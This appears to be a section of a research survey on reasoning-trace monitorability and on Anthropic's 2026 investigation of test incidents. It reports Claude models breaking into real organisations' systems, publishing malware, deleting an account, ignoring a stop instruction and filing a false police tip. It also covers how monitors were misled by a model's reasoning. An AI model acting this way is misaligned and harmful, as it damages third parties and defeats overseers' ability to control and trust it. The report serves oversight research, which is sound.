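Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on such changes in architecture. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that looping doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself. It adds hidden computation before each token, which may reduce the need to write, but a larger ordinary model would have a similar effect.

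Raschka's point is right, but the saving in computing power gives developers a reason to add more hidden computation. How much Astra's design adds depends on its opaque serial depth, which outsiders can't calculate without details of the architecture.

OpenAI's own tests confirm part of the concern. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, which shows that it has less need to write its reasoning down. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting. Astra was also better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards such control as a warning sign because it makes the written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The company is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain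 the increase in control.

That statement concerns control over the text, not the ability to do without it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. Architecture therefore contributes to the problem that Greenblatt raised, but avoiding looped transformers wouldn't solve it. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

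OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model to be better aligned than its predecessor and considers alignment a more important protection than monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this drop could reflect Astra's lower monitorability, since the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The effect may be small, because serious misbehaviour, such as deleting a user's data, is often visible in the model's actions. Still, evidence of good alignment from a monitor can't fully compensate for doubts about that monitor.

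At the launch, Pachocki promised to "withhold scaling" if OpenAI's ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps such a promise only if the company states in advance what the level is and how it will test for it.

### Proposals for disclosure

The two sides had earlier agreed on much of what developers should report. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood were among the roughly forty people who wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper. The paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and methods, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

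Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, turn this into five indicators, one for each condition that they think monitoring depends on:

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
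| People can read the reasoning | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning is faithful | Results of several tests for different kinds of unfaithfulness |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The reasoning improves on actions alone | Results with actions only, reasoning only and both |

The last comparison would expose cases like the expert's hint, in which the monitor didn't need the reasoning. Monitoring may not always require faithfulness. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that monitorability is what matters for monitoring an agent as it runs. Unfaithful reasoning may still help a monitor predict behaviour if the two are usually correlated, but the monitor could then fail without warning in a new situation.

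Davies and Bearman compared disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of the five indicators appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company reported all five, and their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier models, although it found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

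Raw reasoning is the hardest item to share because competitors could use it to train their own models, and it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outside developers only summaries, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Because of the risks of sharing it, Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified groups such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already received raw reasoning from several companies under agreed terms.

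Other proposals concern what a developer may conclude from its results. Li and colleagues want every claim about written reasoning to come with a statement of which links in the argument researchers have tested and which they only assume. Their study of expert hints would justify using the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but not presenting the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the forum user draganover (2026), asks companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks the models can do without written reasoning. That could give some warning of a decline in monitorability before a new model is finished.

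Publicity alone may not stop the decline. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, faced considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. An outsider can use these samples to help check a monitor that reads actions, but can't check whether a monitor read the reasoning correctly unless the company includes the reasoning too.

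## Anthropic's 2026 transcript scans: what logs of real incidents revealed

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It found that Claude, its family of language models, had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests months earlier. Anthropic had almost all the evidence an investigator could want, including full transcripts, written reasoning and the models' weights.

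### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and staff had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed anything.

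In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found that the July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs, from January, was a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

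In all four, the model had to find a secret planted on a simulated target. Anthropic told it in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
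| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test environment shut it down, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, tried to end the task but couldn't because of a fault in the test software, then broke into an outside machine |

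### What the records could settle

The best-supported inference is that the environment was connected to the internet. The transcripts alone might have left some doubt, because a good simulation can imitate replies from public addresses. But the people who ran the environment inspected its configuration and found the open connection.

It is nearly as certain that the agents acted on real systems, though here too the evidence came partly from outside the transcripts. For example, the public repository's security systems had removed the malicious package. The extent of the damage was harder to establish. A day after publishing its September report, Anthropic corrected it to say that the package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and that the research model had entered only one neighbouring system, not several.

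It is much less clear whether the agents believed the systems were real. In July, Anthropic inferred that Claude had believed it was in a simulation from its written reasoning, which regularly described the internet that way. In September, Anthropic withdrew that inference and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" based only on what Claude said it believed. The Next Web's article on the September report, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still attributed the incidents to the model believing the false prompt.

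### Questioning and re-running the models

Anthropic's investigators cut the transcripts off at various points, added a question and let the model answer. They also edited the evidence in the transcripts and let the model continue, to see whether it would act differently. Some of the results of these re-runs were:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
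| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Never stopped |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | Always stopped |
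| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the company's site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site denying permission | Acted in 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |

Good evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 believed its target was real. It mentioned real users in its reasoning without prompting, and in 89% of its answers it agreed that the company was real. Extra evidence that the target was real made almost no difference to its actions, as one would expect if it already believed this. Its actions depended on whether it had permission, which it seldom questioned on its own.

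When investigators replayed the moment at which the research model had stopped, it rarely stopped again, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Early in the run, it wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Investigators showed the run's tool replies one at a time to separate copies of the model, which attributed 79% of them to real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of a real system. Part of that gap is reasonable, because the model had read a prompt stating that there was no internet access and the copies had not. But the model also explained away strong evidence, such as when outside scanners installed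 its package and it treated them as actors in the exercise.

Anthropic also searched the model's activations for signs of what the model believed. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that it was real. These descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards this result as weak evidence.

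### Why later answers are weak evidence

An answer to an inserted question shows what the model writes when it reads the transcript and that question, so it isn't a record of what led to the earlier action. Each question also changed the model's context, and its answers varied for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when investigators described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Its answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package the rate was close to zero. The rate then rose to about 40% when the software replaced the long transcript with a summary to save space, although a summary can't add new evidence.

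The models contradicted themselves when investigators asked follow-up questions. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers. When investigators asked who had given it, and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it had none. That second question is strongly leading, though, so the concession doesn't prove that the model had known all along that it lacked permission.

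Simulated versions of the incidents can't settle the matter either. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only when they had correctly written that the environment was fake.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model attacked a real software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the institute's finding that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged the harm and went ahead. In Anthropic's own re-runs, by contrast, an explicit statement had stopped the original attack, so even a correct account of the model's beliefs might not have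 been enough to predict its behaviour.

### A few incidents among millions of transcripts

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. When cases are this rare, false alarms can be an even bigger problem than they were for the lie-detecting probe. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that the second pass flags 90% of incident transcripts and one in 10,000 harmless ones. Among the 9.2 million transcripts, it would flag about six of the seven real cases and 920 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

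People could check 920 transcripts by hand, although some run to thousands of actions. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 100, they would have 92,000 to check. Without the first pass, even the better of these two detectors would have to run on all 481 million transcripts and would raise about 48,000 false alarms. But the second pass cannot catch an incident that the first pass discards.

A search can also fail before any detector runs. The July search left out the set that contained the January incident, so even a perfect detector would have missed it.

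The wider search found all four known incidents again, but four cases are a small test of its reliability. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, since staff already knew what they looked like. So the finding of no other serious cases is less certain than the size of the search suggests.

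### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to claim it had seen someone matching a description near the scene.

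Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not forbid submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and took another nine days to tell the police, who called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police then found the submission in the website's records. Anthropic and the website had both held records of the event for more than ten weeks, but nobody had recognised it.

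Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, so the tip doesn't contradict its claim to have found no other incidents as serious. But the tip does show that a search for break-ins can miss other kinds of harm. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police found no sign of unauthorised access. The model had used a public form, as any visitor could, and the harm came from the false statement.

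In other cases, one model used a flaw in a university's software to run commands on its server, and another submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

### Finding out in time

A stored log is useful only once someone searches it. Diagnosability means that a failure can be identified with certainty from the log after a limited number of further events, but it doesn't limit how long the log may go unread.

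| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

To prevent harm, someone has to recognise the problem while the agent is still working. The time available varies greatly. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan by action 69, but didn't publish a package until around action 1,400. Someone reading along would have had more than 1,300 actions to stop it. Opus 4.7 was downloading user data about 25 actions after it found the real company, so a daily review of transcripts would probably have been too late.

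Monitors can also misinterpret what they read. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's written reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Earlier monitorability tests had found that access to reasoning usually helps a monitor. It did help with the research model, which the monitor flagged only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had caused. Using monitors both with and without access to reasoning would cover both cases, but would also produce more false alarms.

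Another filter, which Anthropic uses in its coding product to block dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. It wasn't running in these tests because cybersecurity testing looks dangerous even when nothing is wrong.

### Changes to isolation and monitoring

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. A new program checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the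 task and alerts a person, so there is no delay while someone orders a halt.

Outside testers must now commit to running tests without internet access by default and to verifying this before each test. They must also check that the task can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it can't. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the testers are wrong about the environment, as they were in these tests, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

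After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company's new detection tools blocked every reported case when the company tested them. This test was necessary, but staff already knew those cases, so it doesn't show how well the tools would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

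### Outside checks and criticism

In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, no findings appear to be public. METR's other publications don't substitute for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of METR's own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

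By mid-October Anthropic had given METR researchers the same access as its employees. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed this, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a company like this and would spend most of their time keeping up with the material. Outsiders have to rely largely on automated searches because there are hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they would need to test how often those searches miss an incident.

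A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) objected to the phrase "going rogue", arguing that Anthropic's agents had done "exactly what human beings told them to do". That is partly right, since Anthropic had told them to attack a target and hadn't said where to stop. But nobody had told Mythos 5 to publish malware to the public, and Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge its interpretation of that run. In July it said it couldn't yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations involved.
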